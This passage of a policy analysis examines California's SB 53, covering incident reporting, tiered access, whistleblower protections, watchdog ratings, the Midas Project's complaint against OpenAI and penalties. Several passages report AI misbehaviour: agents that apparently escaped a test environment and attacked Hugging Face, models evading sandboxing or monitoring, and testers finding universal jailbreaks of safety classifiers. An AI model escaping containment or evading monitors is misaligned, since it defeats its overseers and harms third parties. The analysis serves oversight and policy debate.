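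The effect on trust is harder to predict. Dunmore would probably lose customers after an announcement, and some of them would be right to leave. But if the story leaked a year later, people would reasonably wonder what else Dunmore and the state had kept quiet.

In this case, only a small part of the report contains dangerous details, and the facts outsiders need most are fairly safe to publish. An exemption for the whole report therefore seems too broad.

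### What the receiving office needs

Kolt and colleagues argue that a government body receiving this kind of information needs the security to protect it, the technical competence to understand it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially.

To act on Dunmore's report, someone at Cal OES would have to realize that the monitoring gap might affect other companies, handle the report before less urgent ones, and find out who made the software. The office would also have to store the report securely, since a collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for hackers.

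Officials with enough skill and access can improve a company's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The testers found several ways around the classifiers that they could not have found from a written summary, including universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. The companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

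Cal OES receives reports through a confidential online portal hosted by its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to the center's web page. The Governor's 2026–27 budget gave Cal OES as a whole $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to a California Senate budget paper. But the office also handles disaster recovery, emergency communications and earthquake safety, so those totals don't show how many people can assess an AI incident. At least one employee, Michael Chen of the Carnegie report, has relevant expertise.

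California is also considering an AI programme to defend against cyberattacks. Cal OES's director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, said it would help the office detect threats sooner and share information, according to Escalon Times' *AI cyber defense program now under consideration*. The programme has a different purpose, but it might bring in people who could understand a report like Dunmore's.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have had California's Department of Justice review incident reports as well as enforce the law. The department estimated that it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff, made up of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, with extra money for outside consultants, according to another analysis from the California Legislature. After SB 53 passed, the department sought $4.3 million for its remaining duties, according to Industry Insider's *DOJ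 Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand test results, interview employees or inspect a model. If a developer wrote in a summary on internal use that it had "resolved a monitoring issue", Cal OES could ask what that meant, but SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to answer. This is a bigger problem than the number of summaries, which Cal OES can probably handle. If eight large developers each sent one every three months, it would receive 32 a year.

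The AI Office can compel a company to answer its requests for information. The news site Forkast reports that the office has sent formal requests to more than 30 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

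It also has far more to read than Cal OES does. Besides the original model reports, it receives an updated report on most of the leading models at least every six months. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two main enforcement units have 71 staff, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise them.

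Even if the Commission fills every post, the two units will have only about 111 people. The policy organization Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the office looks understaffed.

Hiring has also been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as chief scientific adviser.

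### When only officials know

Officials can misjudge a danger that nobody else knows about. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. About five weeks later, an internal Federal Aviation Administration analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the plane's software. The agency had already warned pilots about the fault, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing that December.

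The agency had considered the danger, but passengers, pilots and outside engineers couldn't challenge its judgement because they didn't know about it. Cal OES might similarly decide that a warning about Dunmore's monitoring software could wait, and Harrow would have no chance to disagree.

Officials can also use what they learn for other purposes, such as hacking. The US National Security Agency reportedly spent more than five years using a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers before it told Microsoft. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix by then, but many organizations hadn't installed it.

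If Cal OES sent Dunmore's water program to the federal government, an intelligence agency might be just as tempted to leave the flaw unfixed. SB 53 requires Cal OES to "strongly consider" security risks before it forwards a report, but doesn't limit how the recipient may use the report. Kolt and colleagues list theft by outsiders and misuse by intended recipients among the risks of reporting.

### Sharing information in stages

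Tiered access gives different readers different parts of the same information. Kolt and colleagues made one of the first detailed proposals for tiered access in frontier AI in April 2024. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the other researchers were based, which may help explain why the proposal is careful about commercial secrets.

Government bodies would receive everything, including how developers build and train their models, though a company might send details of a biological danger only to certain agencies. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information on risks, incidents and safeguards. Their versions could leave out the company's name, though readers might still guess it. The proposal would also protect participants from legal liability that arises from taking part, which would encourage candour more than California's secrecy does.

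In Dunmore's case, Cal OES could receive the full report while a cybersecurity agency helped the utilities close the security hole. Harrow would learn about the monitoring gap without seeing the water program or Dunmore's training method, and outside experts could check that the fix worked.

Only developers that contribute information would receive it. This gives companies a reason to join, but it works badly for urgent warnings. If Harrow refused to take part, it would stay exposed to the monitoring flaw, and so would anyone its agents might attack. Warnings about such flaws should probably go to every developer that needs them.

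Deciding what belongs in each tier would also be hard. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a technique for making a model behave safely can also be a commercially valuable capability. Dunmore could label an embarrassing fact about its safeguards as commercial information and withhold it from the experts most likely to object. The proposal has no tier for the public, so it would not help journalists check what officials do with the reports.

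Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication of some facts about internal models, which could help with that. Security researchers have a more developed version of this practice. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began announcing the affected product and the 90-day deadline about a week after reporting a flaw.

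California could treat incidents similarly. Cal OES could post a brief notice within a week of receiving Dunmore's report, giving the date and kind of incident, and Dunmore could publish a fuller account after 90 days. If the utilities needed longer, Dunmore would have to explain why. Without a fixed date, Dunmore might keep delaying publication, and so might Cal OES if it had responded slowly.

Delaying publication works for flaws that someone can fix. If Dunmore's model had instead designed a more dangerous virus, the design would be just as dangerous after 90 days, so officials should keep it secret indefinitely. They could still disclose that the incident had happened.

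California could copy the European rule and require developers to send Cal OES the unredacted versions of their frameworks and model reports when they publish the redacted ones. This would take little extra work, since developers must already keep the unredacted information for five years. Cal OES could then check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid a bad test result, but it would need staff qualified to judge this.

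## Protection for employees who report dangers

Almost everything California learns under SB 53 comes from the developers. If Dunmore leaves the manager's decision out of its incident report, Cal OES can't make the engineer who noticed the long log entries answer questions. The engineer would have to volunteer the information and might be fired for doing so. SB 53 therefore limits what developers can do to employees who report dangers.

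### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the *Time* proposal with Dean Ball, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

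That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the dangers that worried the signatories weren't yet illegal.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, has the same limit. It protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. If no law forbids a company from releasing a dangerous model, the section does not protect an employee who reports only the danger.

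### What employees can now report

SB 53 turned some safety failures into violations of the law, so any employee can now report them under section 1102.5. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, calls this the law's main success for whistleblowers. An employee could tell the state that a developer had ignored its own framework, hidden a critical safety incident or published a misleading account of its risks.

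SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger, even if nobody has broken the law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that a court could read this definition to include anyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

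A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The law doesn't say whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Cal OES isn't on the list, although employees can report violations of the law to it under section 1102.5. Neither law explicitly protects someone who goes to a journalist, even in an emergency.

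LawAI also criticises the lack of confidentiality for reports made outside the company. However, officials must keep the identity of callers to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The danger has to meet SB 53's usual threshold for catastrophic risk, so an employee who expected 49 deaths instead of more than 50 would have no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. But unlike the rest of SB 53, the whistleblower rules cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Dunmore's staff could report a danger from a smaller model that its framework doesn't have to cover.

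Some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, although Anthropic had already published a compliance framework.

### Three people who find the same flaw

Suppose three people at Harrow watch a test of its new model in May. When they ask in a language with few speakers how to make a dangerous virus, the model gives expert help in 45 of 50 attempts. Harrow decides to release the model on 1 June and fix the flaw later. Harrow promises only "appropriate mitigations" in its framework, so the decision doesn't clearly violate it.

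The first person is employed as a safety evaluator and tests models for this danger, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the flaw could lead to more than 50 deaths, she can tell the Attorney General without having to show that Harrow has broken any law.

A sales engineer saw the test while preparing a demonstration for a customer. Managing such risks isn't part of his job, so he probably isn't a covered employee. Section 1102.5 would protect him only if he reasonably believed that Harrow was breaking the law, and he would have to base that belief on the words "appropriate mitigations".

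A self-employed contractor, whom Harrow had hired to attack its safeguards, discovered the flaw. Neither law protects her, because both cover only employees. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court to treat her as an employee, but she would be taking a big risk. Harrow could decline to renew her contract. Her safest option might be to tell the evaluator about the flaw and hope the evaluator reports it.

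On 1 June Harrow releases the model and claims in the accompanying report that its filters "reliably block" questions about making viruses. The claim probably violates SB 53's ban on misleading statements, so the sales engineer can now report it with much more confidence. But by then the public has the model, and the contractor, who knows most about the flaw, still has no protection.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

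A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report dangers and violations anonymously within the company. It must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused in the report. This would make it hard for a middle manager to suppress a complaint.

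SB 53 doesn't define what makes a channel reasonable. LawAI warns that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the channel, whose duty is to the company, not the employee. The law also doesn't forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. If only four people worked on Harrow's virus tests, its managers could probably guess which of them made it.

Under SB 53, an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous reporting channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to be protected against retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, be identified and then fired, and have no claim under the law's retaliation rule.

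### Contracts, retaliation and lawsuits

SB 53 bans contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. It also bans contracts that prevent them from making reports protected by section 1102.5. All frontier developers, large or small, must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

These rules would have only partly helped Kokotajlo. If he had been a covered employee, OpenAI could not have used an exit agreement to stop him from going to the Attorney General. But he wanted to be free to warn the public, and SB 53 doesn't stop a company from asking employees to promise not to criticise it in the press. The law also doesn't mention former employees, so it is unclear how far it protects someone who makes a report after leaving.

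Covered employees can sue over retaliation themselves under SB 53, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. By contrast, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the law's publication rules.

Suppose Harrow fires the evaluator three weeks after she reports the flaw and says it needed to cut costs. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. Harrow must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. Harrow could support its case with a list of job cuts planned before her report, and she could respond with an excellent performance review from the previous month.

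She could also ask a judge for a temporary order, which might give her back her job while the case continued. She would need to show only reasonable cause to believe that Harrow had broken the rule, and the judge would have to consider whether her dismissal might discourage her colleagues from reporting dangers. An appeal by Harrow would not suspend the order. If she won the case, the court could make Harrow pay her legal fees.

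It is less clear what else an employee could win. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or other compensation, and that it lets companies require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. LawAI, however, thinks the Labor Code's existing remedies, including damages, apply.

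The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than eleven minutes, so lawsuits are probably the stronger deterrent.

### Why the protection became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 protected any employee who reported a critical risk, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists removing contractors from the protections as one of the concessions to the bill's opponents.

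The San Francisco Public Press, a local news site, was very critical of California's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in December, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Winshell had earlier reported, in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Luskin worries that employees will stay silent if they can't tell whether their concerns meet the law's high threshold.

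Senator Wiener argued for the bill in a statement to the committee before those articles appeared. He emphasised that developers could no longer silence or punish covered employees who reported catastrophic risks, and that large developers would have to provide an anonymous reporting channel. He did not explain why contractors had lost their protection.

There is a reasonable case for protecting only covered employees when they report lawful dangers. LawAI accepts that people who manage a risk are likely to make better-informed reports about it, and other employees can still report violations under section 1102.5, so "illusion" seems too strong. But this argument doesn't justify excluding contractors, because AI companies often hire them to attack safeguards and evaluate models. The proposals Newsom released in November 2026 would cover contractors and former employees.

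The high threshold is also hard to defend. LawAI calls it unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person. Nobody can estimate precisely how many deaths a new model could cause, yet an employee who underestimates the danger would lose protection under California's rule.

### Europe and the federal bill

European law and a bill in Congress would both protect more people than SB 53 does.

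| Rules | Status | Who has protection | What they can report | Where they can report outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered employees | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities |
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | All employees | Violations of the law | Government and law enforcement agencies |
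| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | AI Office channel open since November 2025; protection due from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former workers, among others | Violations of the AI Act | AI Office and national authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees; contractors | Security weaknesses; violations of federal law; failure to respond to serious dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General and Congress |

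People can report suspected violations of the AI Act through the AI Office's encrypted website, anonymously if they wish. European law has less need than California's for a separate category of lawful dangers, because it requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model with Harrow's flaw might therefore be a violation in itself, which all three people could report. The directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation, which LawAI considers relevant in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. But it is unclear how much a European law could help someone fired in California by an American company.

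The federal bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used this standard for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so all three people at Harrow would have a good chance of protection. The text published by the U.S. Congress explicitly allows reports to any member or committee of Congress, while it is unclear whether SB 53 does. A worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, and the employer couldn't enforce an earlier arbitration agreement.

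SB 53 is stronger than the federal proposal in some ways. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to ban agreements that discourage reporting and to let judges issue early orders against retaliation. California already has versions of both. AIWI also wants protection for people who go public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which neither SB 53 nor the federal proposal provides.

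Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

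### Reports and disputes since January 2026

It is unclear whether any employee has used SB 53's protections. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from public-records requests, and the first anonymized yearly summary of them isn't due until 1 January 2027. A lawsuit over retaliation would normally be public, but a settlement or arbitration might not be.

A dispute from January 2026 shows the limits of SB 53's protection. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her firing, SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected her for objecting, because harm to children from a chatbot doesn't fit its definition of catastrophic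 risk. She might have had protection under section 1102.5 if she had reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal.

The attack on Hugging Face raises a similar problem. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen the irregular activity in May and warned the Attorney General that the test environment wasn't secure. To be protected for reporting a danger that broke no law, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to fear something far more destructive than the actual attack.

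Even a protected warning might not have changed anything. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. SB 53 would have let the Attorney General pass the warning on to other officials but not order OpenAI to stop the test.

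## Whether journalists, researchers and campaigners can use the disclosures

Unlike employees, most outsiders can't see how a developer behaves and have to rely on what it publishes. SB 53 gives them a safety framework from each large developer and a report on each new model. They can use these documents to criticise a company, but they can't make the company or the state respond.

### What outsiders can do

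Suppose a university researcher reads Harrow's claim that its filters "reliably block" questions about making viruses. She buys an ordinary subscription, asks the questions in several less common languages, and gets expert-level help in most attempts. She can give her results to a journalist, a group that scores AI companies, or the Attorney General.

None of this requires legal standing, which is the right to bring a case and usually depends on having suffered some harm, such as losing money. She would need standing to sue Harrow, but only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, so even someone injured by Harrow's model couldn't sue for them. An investor who lost money because of a false safety claim might be able to sue under other laws.

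She could also go to companies Harrow depends on. An insurer could refuse to cover Harrow without seeing the test results behind the words "reliably block", and a bank could refuse to buy the model without them. They have more influence over Harrow than she does because it wants their business. But they probably know little about viruses, so they would need her to explain why the claim is wrong. She could also take her results to legislators and argue for a stricter law.

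Harrow's flaw is easy to demonstrate because anyone can use the model. Outsiders have a much harder time checking what a company does internally, which was the difficulty in an early accusation under SB 53.

### The accusation against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). Within five days the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by ignoring safeguards that the framework required. Nolan (2026) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

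The allegation depends on a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists the risks from each dangerous ability and the corresponding safeguards. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards include protection "against misalignment" during "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means acting against the developer's intentions, for example by deceiving it or sabotaging its research. The rule concerns extensive use inside OpenAI, so how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model matters more than its release to customers.

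OpenAI had already responded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of release. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a whole cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

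The table mentions long-range autonomy only in the column on risks. The column on safeguards does not make it a condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because these safeguards address the risk that the table links to autonomy.

However, the Midas Project probably has the better reading. Another part of the framework already seems to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category, so the separate rule for cybersecurity adds very little if OpenAI is right. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written months before the dispute, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment.

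Even on its own reading, OpenAI needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for this and relied on substitute tests. According to the card, US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over "tens of hours of analysis". This makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain, though it isn't the same as carrying out an attack alone.

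OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model was that capable. It did not take the same precaution on autonomy, where its tests were weaker.

OpenAI came close to conceding that the safeguards were missing. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months and thought the results suggested a low risk of misalignment. But the monitoring was not in real time, so it couldn't stop a model from causing harm. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring was not adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI had probably broken it.

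### What happened next

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. SB 53 doesn't require the office to answer complaints from the public, so a group could make a well-founded complaint and never learn whether the office investigated it.

The case shows that outsiders can find a possible violation quickly. The two main documents were public, and the accusation appeared within days. But the accusation was possible only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise and was then candid about its monitoring.

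The documents couldn't settle the dispute, because outsiders couldn't see how widely OpenAI staff had used the model or what the company's Safety Advisory Group had read before concluding that the model lacked autonomy. Unlike the Midas Project, the Attorney General could seek that evidence in an investigation.

OpenAI said it would state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions of the framework. That would make the commitment narrower than the one the Midas Project relied on. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" given how little SB 53 requires.

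The complaint identified a real weakness. The framework's column on risks includes models that get around "sandboxing or monitoring services". Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Those agents ran on newer models, so nobody can say whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI has since said that it monitors all agentic uses of Astra, a later model, including during training, and that the monitors can trigger a response to interrupt dangerous activity. This is much closer to what the Midas Project wanted. But OpenAI introduced the monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, which is a more likely reason for the change than the Midas Project's complaint, by then six months old.

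### Rating the companies

Few people have time to compare a framework with a system card line by line, so several groups publish ratings. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute publishes the index twice a year and, according to its summary, hopes to create "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards.

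For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. It used public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven experts then gave each company letter grades in whichever of six areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

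| Company | Grade, summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | No |

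The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's grade, because it gives the experts more evidence to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. A low grade may therefore mean that a company is secretive, careless or both.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. A company that exaggerated its safeguards could therefore score better than an honest rival. The institute also can't grade some important precautions, such as spending on security to protect model weights, because companies rarely disclose them.

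The Future of Life Institute also has a stake in the results. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and poor grades support its case. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A very careful company could still disagree with that call. None of this makes the grades wrong, but a sceptical reader should check the evidence the institute publishes before relying on them.

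SaferAI rates companies only on risk management, using criteria like those of Stelling and colleagues. In 2025 Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent, and SaferAI rated no company better than "weak". It has since updated the ratings, most recently in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its section on frameworks, though the institute's own experts assign the grades. The two projects therefore aren't independent, and criticism of a framework by both shouldn't count as two separate findings.

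### Whether companies respond to the ratings

There is little sign that the ratings have made companies safer. Between the last two editions of the index, one company's grade rose and four fell. The index also gained two indicators and a new reviewer, so a small change in a grade may not reflect a change in behaviour.

Meta is the strongest candidate for a company that improved because of its grade, but the law seems a more likely explanation than a D from the Future of Life Institute. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's ranking, and the institute credits it with a more detailed framework. The institute also notes that Meta and four other companies expanded their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

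Companies have been slow to fix the faults that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* identifies. The winter 2025 edition criticised them for lacking independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The summer 2026 edition made similar criticisms and reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally. An earlier press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), reported incremental progress at some companies.

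A company can also stop cooperating. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for the latest one. Its grade fell to an F, but there was no other obvious consequence.

The ratings reach people who might put pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) used the index to suggest that voluntary safety promises were eroding before governments had replaced them. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the grades as raising questions about AI vendors, and a business customer might use them the same way. But a customer who wants one of the most capable models has few alternatives, and the three highest-rated companies already sell some of the most popular ones. Low grades may hurt a smaller company more if customers can easily replace its product.

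### Few people and little access

Very few people do this work. Two other rating projects, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, both belong to Zach Stein-Perlman. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated them in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

Small groups are also vulnerable to legal pressure. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Encode, a three-person organisation, had accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to Encode and the Midas Project during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, and said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI's motive, answering a subpoena could take up much of a small group's time.

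Developers, government agencies and funders also hire people with the skills to check developers. Besides the Carnegie writers who moved to Anthropic and Cal OES, Ziosi lists two people who now work at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. They may do useful work there, but an expert who works for a developer can no longer judge it independently, and one who works for a funder may have to judge groups the funder supports.

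More funding could pay for more watchdogs, but it wouldn't give them access to the evidence. The cybersecurity section of OpenAI's system card publicly summarizes an internal report, and OpenAI withheld some of that report's details partly because attackers might use them. Some testers got early access to the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only about ten hours of manual work to find a way to bypass the safeguards on many of OpenAI's test questions, and the public knows this only because OpenAI chose to report it.

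Companies' documents are also difficult to compare. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic published a 212-page system card, while OpenAI published much less, according to thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. A longer report isn't necessarily better, and OpenAI's shorter one contained the admission about its monitoring.

Outsiders therefore need four things that SB 53 doesn't provide: commitments specific enough to show when a company has broken them, test results in a common format, access for independent testers, and an official who must report what happened to complaints. The last would cost the least. California could require the Attorney General to acknowledge complaints and publish a yearly count of how many led to an investigation, without naming the companies.

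### Where outside pressure has worked

Outsiders have sometimes changed what a company does. OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements in 2024 after journalists reported on them. In May 2025 it abandoned a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, after discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes how more than 50 organisations later asked California's Attorney General to revisit the deal that allowed OpenAI's restructuring, because they thought it protected the nonprofit's mission too weakly.

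Journalism can also prompt officials to act. On 4 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, citing reports by Reuters and the technology site Tom's Hardware. They demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California was not among the 15 states. The coalition relied on laws such as consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), so it could respond to an incident that California said OpenAI didn't have to report.

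On 9 September, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) drew attention to the gap in SB 53. Nine days later, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to consider wider incident reporting. The article may have added to the pressure on him, but the attack itself had given him a good reason to act.

None of these successes depended much on the documents SB 53 requires. Journalists and campaigners mostly used leaks, company announcements and evidence from court cases, and they did best when someone with legal power took up their complaint.

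Campaigners have probably had the most influence on the laws themselves. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, according to the California State Assembly. The Secure AI Project also supported the Illinois bill from the start. That bill revived an outside audit requirement that New York's legislators had dropped over industry opposition, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Two frontier developers endorsed it. When the requirement takes effect in 2028, the auditors should be able to examine evidence that the Midas Project could not.

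## Penalties, lawsuits and constitutional challenges

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53, but only California's Attorney General can ask a court to fine a developer for violating the law. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he relied on older, more general laws.

### What a violation can cost

A large frontier developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million. The Attorney General has to prove the case to a judge because Cal OES can't impose a fine itself.

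SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its monitoring software every week, then skips ten weeks. The Attorney General could count ten violations, with penalties of up to $10 million, while the developer would argue that it broke one promise.

A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that could owe it, one with revenue just above $500 million. If Dunmore took in $20 billion a year, it would take in $1 million every 26 minutes. The table shows the maximum fines for a company of that size.

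| Rules | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion revenue | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | None |
| New York, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
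| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Depends on the number of violations | A court can order a company to stop an unlawful practice |

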